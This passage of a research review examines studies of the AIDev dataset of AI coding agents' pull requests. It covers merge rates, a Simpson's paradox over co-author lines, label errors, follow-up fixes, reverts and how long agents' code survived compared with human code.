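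Agents did not necessarily depend more on such help than people did. *On the Use of Agentic Coding*, which used data from outside AIDev, found that 54.9% of merged Claude Code PRs needed no revision, compared with 58.5% of merged human PRs. The amount of revision did not differ significantly either. Nearly half of the revised Claude Code PRs needed a bug fix, so review caught real faults in code that projects eventually accepted.

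### How the mix of agents can reverse a result

Developers chose an agent, decided what to give it and often merged the result themselves, so the agents were not randomly assigned to projects, tasks or users. Yoshioka and colleagues found that facts about the person or account submitting a PR were the most important predictors of a merge, for human and agentic PRs alike. An agent can therefore have a high acceptance rate because trusted developers use it in projects that readily accept PRs. For example, Codex's lead over Claude Code disappeared when Mazloomzadeh and colleagues accounted for differences between projects.

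Yu and colleagues found an example of this problem in version 4 when they compared PRs with and without a co-author line in their commits. Projects merged 55.6% of the PRs with the line and 77.5% of those without it. When Yu and colleagues removed Codex from the data, the difference reversed, and PRs with the line had an acceptance rate 23.7 points higher than those without it. The overall difference therefore does not show that crediting a co-author puts maintainers off.

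The figures for each agent explain the reversal. The last row is calculated from the others.

| Agent | PRs | Share with the line | Merged, with the line | Merged, without the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 35,521 | 1.2% | 79.3% | 82.9% |
| Copilot | 23,496 | 89.8% | 55.1% | 13.2% |
| Devin | 6,172 | 95.7% | 56.2% | 29.4% |
| Cursor | 4,059 | 84.6% | 50.8% | 61.4% |
| Claude Code | 1,942 | 78.4% | 65.6% | 64.8% |
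| Jules | 487 | 3.3% | 62.5% | 58.0% |
| All agents | 71,677 | 45.2% | 55.6% | 77.5% |
| All except Codex | 36,156 | 88% | 55% | 32% |

Codex wrote half of all the PRs and almost never used the line, so it accounts for about 35,100 of the 39,259 PRs without it, or 89%. The acceptance rate for PRs without the line therefore mostly reflects Codex's own rate. Codex's PRs in this group were accepted 82.9% of the time and the other 11% about 32% of the time, which gives 77.5% overall. Nearly all the PRs with the line came from other agents, which had lower acceptance rates, so the original comparison was in effect between Codex and the other agents. This kind of reversal is called Simpson's paradox.

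The 23.7-point advantage comes largely from Copilot, which opens a PR before it starts work, and isn't an effect of the line either. Most of Copilot's PRs without the line were drafts with a single commit, and projects merged few of them. Within the same projects, Copilot's PRs with the line still had an acceptance rate 35.4 points higher than those without it. When Yu and colleagues kept only PRs with more than one commit, the difference fell to −1.1 points. Devin's gap fell from 26.8 points to 2.8 within projects. Neither remaining difference is distinguishable from zero.

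Codex also raises the agents' combined acceptance rate in version 4 from about 53% to 67.6%. The gap between agents and humans can therefore change by about 15 points depending on how many Codex PRs are in the sample, even if no agent gets better or worse.

### Errors in the labels

Some PRs in the human sample were not written by humans. Duma and colleagues removed 1,044 of the 6,618 human PRs, about one in six, because ordinary bots or AI tools had created them. Rahman and colleagues audited 200 human PRs and estimated that 21.0% came from automation bots, mostly programs that update the software libraries a project relies on. Another 5.5% contained evidence that an AI tool had written the code or the description.

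Hidden AI work among the human PRs probably makes the gap between human and agent acceptance rates look too small. Suppose that agents wrote 5.5% of the human PRs in the first release, and that projects merged them at the agents' average rate of 53%. The true human rate would then be about 78%, instead of 76.8%. AI use that leaves no trace could make the error larger, but its acceptance rate is unknown.

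The effect of ordinary bots is harder to predict. A 2021 study cited in *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) found that projects merged 37% of bots' PRs and 73% of human ones. If projects merged the bot PRs in AIDev at a similarly low rate, removing them would raise the human rate and widen the gap by several points. But if projects routinely merged the bots' library updates, removing them would narrow the gap.

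The agents' labels contain errors too. Rahman and colleagues describe an audit of 325 merged agentic PRs. The agent had made substantive code changes in 88.9% of them, including 21.8% where a person had too. People had written 6.2% of the PRs, and the rest were unclear. If projects merged the mislabelled human PRs at the usual human rate, these errors raised the agents' overall acceptance rate by only about one point. Counting jointly written PRs as the agents' own successes may overstate the agents' ability more, but the audit covered only merged PRs, so it doesn't show how common joint work was among rejected ones.

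### What remains of the original argument

The claim that benchmarks overstate how often agents' code is ready to merge still holds, but METR's experiment supports it much better than AIDev does. AIDev supports the narrower conclusion that, up to June 2025, popular projects merged agents' PRs less often than PRs labelled as human. The label errors whose direction can be predicted would have made this gap look smaller, so they probably didn't create it. Rankings of the agents are less reliable, because projects, users and review habits differed from agent to agent.

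It is unclear how much of the gap in acceptance rates between humans and agents was due to agents writing worse code. The two studies that counted failed tests as a reason for rejection covered only agents' PRs. Nakashima and colleagues included human PRs, but relied on discussions that usually didn't include a reason for the rejection. To settle the question, researchers would need to check rejected PRs of both kinds for faulty code in the same way, preferably using PRs from the same projects.

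## What happened to the agents' code after it was merged?

The first paper on AIDev includes a small case study of the developer who used Codex to submit 164 PRs in three days to a project called Chronicle-Wire. Li and colleagues compared these with the developer's 176 earlier PRs by cyclomatic complexity, which is the number of independent paths through the code. A function that runs straight from top to bottom has a complexity of 1, and each "if" statement or loop adds 1. Complexity changed in 9.1% of the Codex PRs and 23.3% of the human ones.

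Codex's changes were therefore structurally simpler on the whole. But the percentages amount to about 15 PRs that changed complexity in three days, compared with 41 in more than three years, so the code's structure may have been changing much faster with Codex. One developer's use of one agent can't show whether agents generally write simpler code or this developer gave Codex the simpler jobs. A change in complexity also isn't good or bad in itself. Researchers had to follow merged PRs in many projects to learn how well agents' code held up.

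### Follow-up fixes

*Who Finishes the Job?* found that 4.5% of merged agentic PRs in AIDev's projects with at least 500 stars had a confirmed fix in a later PR. It first searched for possible fixes, which were PRs that reached the same project within 30 days, carried AIDev's "fix" label and changed at least one of the same files. The search ignored files that change in nearly every PR, such as changelogs. Of the merged agentic PRs, 22.9% had a possible fix. A language model then assessed whether the later PR repaired something that the earlier one had introduced. A researcher checked 60 of the fixes confirmed by the model, and 54 were correct.

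The study compared agentic and human PRs from the same period, up to 28 June 2025. Confirmed fixes followed 74 of 2,012 agentic PRs (3.68%) and 95 of 4,063 human PRs (2.34%). Within the same projects, the odds that an agentic PR would need a fix were 1.62 times the odds for a human one. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.10 to 2.39, so the evidence for a difference is fairly good, but the size of the difference is uncertain. The absolute gap is small, about one extra fix for every 75 merged PRs. The study did not match the PRs by task or size, so some of the gap may come from differences in the work. Both rates are probably too low, because the search missed repairs that took more than 30 days or changed only other files.

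The agent that wrote the original PR also wrote 69.6% of the 263 confirmed fixes to agentic PRs. People wrote 27.4%, and other agents or bots wrote the rest. Among agents whose PRs had more than a handful of confirmed fixes, the share of self-written fixes ranged from 59.2% for Codex to 95.0% for Copilot. These figures don't show who found the faults, since a developer who noticed a bug in Codex's code may have asked Codex to fix it.

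Agentic PRs with more commits before the merge were more likely to need fixes afterwards. Within a project, a PR with ten times as many commits as another had 6.1 times the odds of a confirmed fix, after adjusting for the number of files changed.

### Reverts and differences between agents

A project can also revert (undo) a change. In *Not All Agents Are Equal*, Kraishan (2026) identified the file that each merged PR changed most, then searched the next 90 days of commits to that file for messages describing a revert. The table shows these results alongside the fix rates from *Who Finishes the Job?*, which used fewer, more popular projects.

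| | PRs checked for reverts | Reverted within 90 days | PRs checked for fixes | Confirmed fix within 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 17,756 | 6.1% | 2,049 | 5.5% |
| Claude Code | 267 | 10.5% | 63 | 3.2% |
| Cursor | 946 | 11.4% | 153 | 5.2% |
| Copilot | 2,094 | 12.5% | 721 | 3.5% |
| Devin | 2,185 | 14.5% | 1,519 | 3.7% |
| Humans | 3,035 | 11.5% | – | – |

Codex has the lowest revert rate but the highest fix rate. Only Codex's and Devin's revert rates differ from the human rate by more than chance would explain.

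Codex's low revert rate is weak evidence that its code was better than people's. The comparison has the same problem as the one for acceptance rates, because at least 8,000 of the Codex PRs came from projects outside the human sample, and those projects may revert changes less often. The search for reverts could also count a commit that undid someone else's change to the same file, which may be why the human rate is as high as one in nine.

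Kraishan also measured churn, the number of later commits to the most-changed file per 100 changed lines in the PR. Claude Code had the lowest median, 0.5 compared with 5.3 for humans. But its typical PR was more than nine times as long (495 changed lines compared with 52), so dividing by length could produce almost the whole difference even if the files in both groups received the same number of later commits.

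### Security

*Security in the Age of AI Teammates* examined the security-related PRs in the challenge release. A keyword search followed by a manual check identified 1,293 of them, about 4% of the popular subset. Agents worked more on general protection, such as tests, documentation, configuration and error handling, than on fixing known vulnerabilities. Projects merged a smaller share of these PRs than of other agentic PRs and took longer to decide on them. The paper interprets this as closer scrutiny, which is plausible, though a long wait can also mean that no reviewer was available. Rejection was more closely associated with complex changes and wordy text than with explicit security topics.

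Kraishan searched the code in 8,933 merged and unmerged PRs for patterns that can signal security risks, such as passwords written into a program. At least one pattern appeared in 2.9% of agentic PRs and 4.6% of human ones. The rate for Claude Code was 9.5%, but its PRs were also longer, so there was more code in which a match could occur. A match is only a warning sign, since many such patterns turn out to be harmless.

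### How long the code survived

Some industry reports suggested that AI-assisted code was "disposable", meaning that developers soon rewrote or removed it. *Will It Survive?* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) tested this idea on 854,139 lines of code from 2,802 merged PRs (1,470 by agents and 1,332 by humans) in 215 AIDev projects. It tracked each line from its merge until a later commit changed or deleted it, or until the end of 2025. Every line was merged at least five months before then.

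Their main measure is the hazard ratio, which compares how quickly developers change agents' lines and human lines. If on a given day developers change 10 of every 1,000 human lines that are still untouched, a hazard ratio of 0.8 means that they change 8 of every 1,000 untouched agent lines that day. A ratio below 1 means that agents' lines last longer than human lines.

Rahman and colleagues grouped Copilot, Codex, Cursor and Claude Code as "supervised" agents, because a developer usually starts and reviews their work. They kept Devin separate because its maker sells it as an autonomous engineer. In their main analysis, which compared code within the same project, the hazard ratio was 0.76 for the supervised agents (confidence interval 0.65 to 0.87) and 0.95 for Devin, which is not distinguishable from 1.

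The supervised agents' advantage appeared only after the first two weeks. By day 14, developers had changed 8.3% of the agents' lines and 9.6% of human lines, a difference that could be due to chance. After day 90, they changed the agents' lines at about half the rate of human lines (hazard ratio 0.47). But projects had merged most of the supervised agents' PRs later in the year than the human PRs, so the two sets of lines were tracked over different months. When Rahman and colleagues compared only PRs from the same project and month, the ratio was 0.96. That estimate is imprecise because few projects had both kinds of PR in one month, but timing may explain part of the advantage.

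Even a reliable difference in survival would not prove a difference in quality. Code can remain unchanged because it works, because nobody uses it or because nobody has found its faults. The comparison also includes only lines from merged PRs, and projects had already rejected a larger share of agents' work than of people's.

### How the method changes the verdict

In a follow-up study, Rahman and colleagues analysed the same code in 88 ways to see how much their conclusions depended on the method. Each analysis combined defensible choices about which lines to include, how to track them, what counts as a change and which human code to compare them with.

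How to weight the code was one of the study's most important choices, because a few huge PRs can determine the result if every line counts equally. One Devin PR added 36,537 lines, or 41.7% of all Devin's lines in the study, and developers later changed only 4.8% of them. Giving each PR equal weight prevents this. Another option is to count each block of adjacent lines once, which gives more influence to PRs with many small edits. The table shows the hazard ratios for agents' code compared with human code from all 215 projects.

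| What counts equally | Supervised agents | Devin |
|---|---|---|
| Each line | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Each PR | 0.72 | 1.19 |
| Each block of lines | 0.83 | 1.56 |

Devin's code seems to last slightly longer than human code by the first measure but to change much sooner by the last. Both can be right because they measure different things. Giving each PR equal weight is the right choice for finding out what happened to a typical PR.

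The results above exclude third-party code and automatically generated files. The exclusion matters because a project can replace thousands of such lines at once, and 96% of the lines that the researchers identified as third-party or generated by file path were in human PRs. Including them lowers the supervised agents' ratio from 0.89 to 0.38, a difference that has little to do with code quality.

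The choice of projects also affects the comparison, because some projects rewrite all their code more often than others. Only 31 of the 215 projects contained Devin's code, and these tended to have more contributors. With each line counting equally, Devin's ratio is 0.90 against human code from all projects, but 0.62 against human code from those 31. It is 1.06 if each line is compared only with lines from its own project. This comparison is the fairest, but 31 projects are too few for a precise estimate.

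The other major problem is statistical uncertainty. A single commit can change thousands of lines, so its lines are not independent pieces of evidence. Clustering errors by project accounts for this by treating all the lines from one project as related. With clustered errors, Devin's estimate of 0.90 has a confidence interval of 0.43 to 1.89. Treating every line as independent narrows the interval to 0.88 to 0.91, which makes the estimate look like firm evidence of a difference.

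The next table gives the results of all 88 analyses. Each cell lists how many found that agents' code lasted longer, how many found no significant difference and how many found that it changed sooner.

| Agents | Human code used for comparison | Every line independent | Errors clustered by project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | All projects | 21 / 0 / 1 | 13 / 9 / 0 |
| Supervised | Same project | 21 / 0 / 1 | 11 / 10 / 1 |
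| Devin | All projects | 5 / 2 / 15 | 1 / 18 / 3 |
| Devin | Same project | 11 / 4 / 7 | 0 / 22 / 0 |

The supervised agents' result is fairly stable. Of their 44 hazard ratios, 42 were below 1. Rahman and colleagues tested for chance by shuffling the agent and human labels 500 times, and fewer than 1% of the shuffles produced as many significant results as the real labels. The only contrary result with clustered errors came from an analysis that tracked code by line number. That method wrongly counts a line as changed when someone inserts text above it, and in a manual check only 36% of the changes it reported were real.

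However, the result applies mainly to Copilot. When code was compared within the same projects and each line counted equally, Copilot's ratio was 0.65 (interval 0.46 to 0.95). The intervals for Codex, Cursor and Claude Code all included 1. Reviewers had often asked for changes to Copilot's PRs before merging them, so its code may have lasted longer partly because people had already improved it.

For Devin, the three "changed sooner" results could easily be due to chance. But the lack of a difference within projects doesn't show that Devin's code lasted as long as people's. With only 31 projects, the study could reliably detect only a large difference, with Devin's lines changing at less than a third or more than three times the human rate.

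### Effects on whole projects

Following individual lines can miss effects on the rest of a project. *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (Agarwal, He and Vasilescu, 2026) therefore compared projects before and after their first agentic PR, using a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose a project's monthly commits rise from 20 to 30 after it adopts an agent, while those of similar projects without agents rise from 20 to 24. The method attributes the extra 6 commits to the agent, assuming both groups would otherwise have followed the same trend.

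The study started from AIDev and extended the search for agentic PRs to November 2025. It included projects with at least 10 stars and 10 agentic PRs, and matched them to others with the same main language and similar earlier activity. It separated projects by whether they contained configuration files from AI code editors before their first agentic PR. The final samples had 401 projects without such files beforehand, matched to 606 others, and 117 projects with them, matched to 73.

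| Average monthly outcome after adoption | No sign of AI editors | Earlier use of AI editors |
|---|---|---|
| Commits | +36.3% | +3.1% |
| Lines added | +76.6% | −6.3% |
| Warnings about the code | +17.7% | +19.0% |
| Cognitive complexity | +34.9% | +42.9% |
| Density of comments | +4.3% | +22.3% |

The warnings come from SonarQube, which scans code for likely problems without running it. SonarQube also calculates cognitive complexity, an estimate of how hard the code is for a person to follow. Output rose substantially only in projects with no sign of earlier AI tools. Complexity rose both in those projects and in projects with signs of earlier AI tools, even after Agarwal and colleagues adjusted for the amount of code. The rise in warnings was statistically significant only in the projects without such signs, which were a much larger group.

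These results are better evidence about cause than a simple comparison of projects with and without agents, but they have weaknesses. In projects that already used AI editors, complexity was unusually high two months before the first agentic PR, so the agents cannot have caused all of the difference. Requiring at least 10 agentic PRs also selected projects that stayed active after adoption, which may exaggerate the growth in output. In projects with no earlier AI tools, lines added more than tripled in the first month. Agents may have greatly increased output, or developers may have adopted them when they were about to start a large piece of work.

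The Chronicle-Wire case does not rule out an increase in total complexity, because a large number of agentic PRs can make a project more complex even if few of them change the program's structure.

### Why the studies disagree

One study found that agentic PRs needed more fixes, and another found that agents' code lasted at least as long as human code. Both can be true because fixes are such a small share of edits that a higher fix rate would barely affect the total. Using their own AIDev sample, Rahman and colleagues compared the odds that agentic and human PRs would have any of their lines changed within 30 days. Within the same projects, the odds ratio for agentic PRs was 0.86, not significantly different from 1. *Who Finishes the Job?* found an odds ratio of 1.62 for confirmed fixes.

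An edit may not change what the code does. To satisfy an automated style check, one commit in the project lingo.dev reformatted 128 lines that Devin had written. The survival analysis counted all 128 as modified, though only 17 of the edits changed the code's structure. A project may also delete a file because the code was bad or because it no longer needs the feature. Whole-file deletions accounted for 29.2% of the changes to Devin's lines and 27.8% of the changes to human lines.

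Studies also disagree about who maintains agents' code. People made 87.7% of the commits that changed it in Rahman and colleagues' data, whereas agents wrote most of the confirmed fixes in *Who Finishes the Job?*. This is again partly because Rahman and colleagues counted all edits, while *Who Finishes the Job?* counted only repairs. The studies also identified authors differently, which probably explains some of the gap. Rahman and colleagues used account names, which treats Codex's commits as human work because Codex works under the developer's account. *Who Finishes the Job?* used AIDev's labels instead. The 87.7% is therefore likely to be too high, although people also made 85.7% of the changes to code by Devin, which has its own account.

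It is less clear whether agents' code contains more defects. Rahman and colleagues used language models to classify the purpose of each later commit and corrected for the models' errors. About 24% of the commits that changed each group's code fixed defects, whether the code came from supervised agents, Devin or people. But they cite a study of 182 projects by Xia and Miller, which found that the hazard of a corrective change was 1.49 times as high for agents' lines as for people's. When Rahman and colleagues repeated that analysis on AIDev, the ratio was 0.68 when they identified fixes by keywords and 1.37 when they used language models. Neither result was statistically significant. The language models' classifications matched human judgements much more closely than the keywords did, so 1.37 is the more credible estimate, but it is too uncertain to contradict the studies that found more fixes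 to agents' code.
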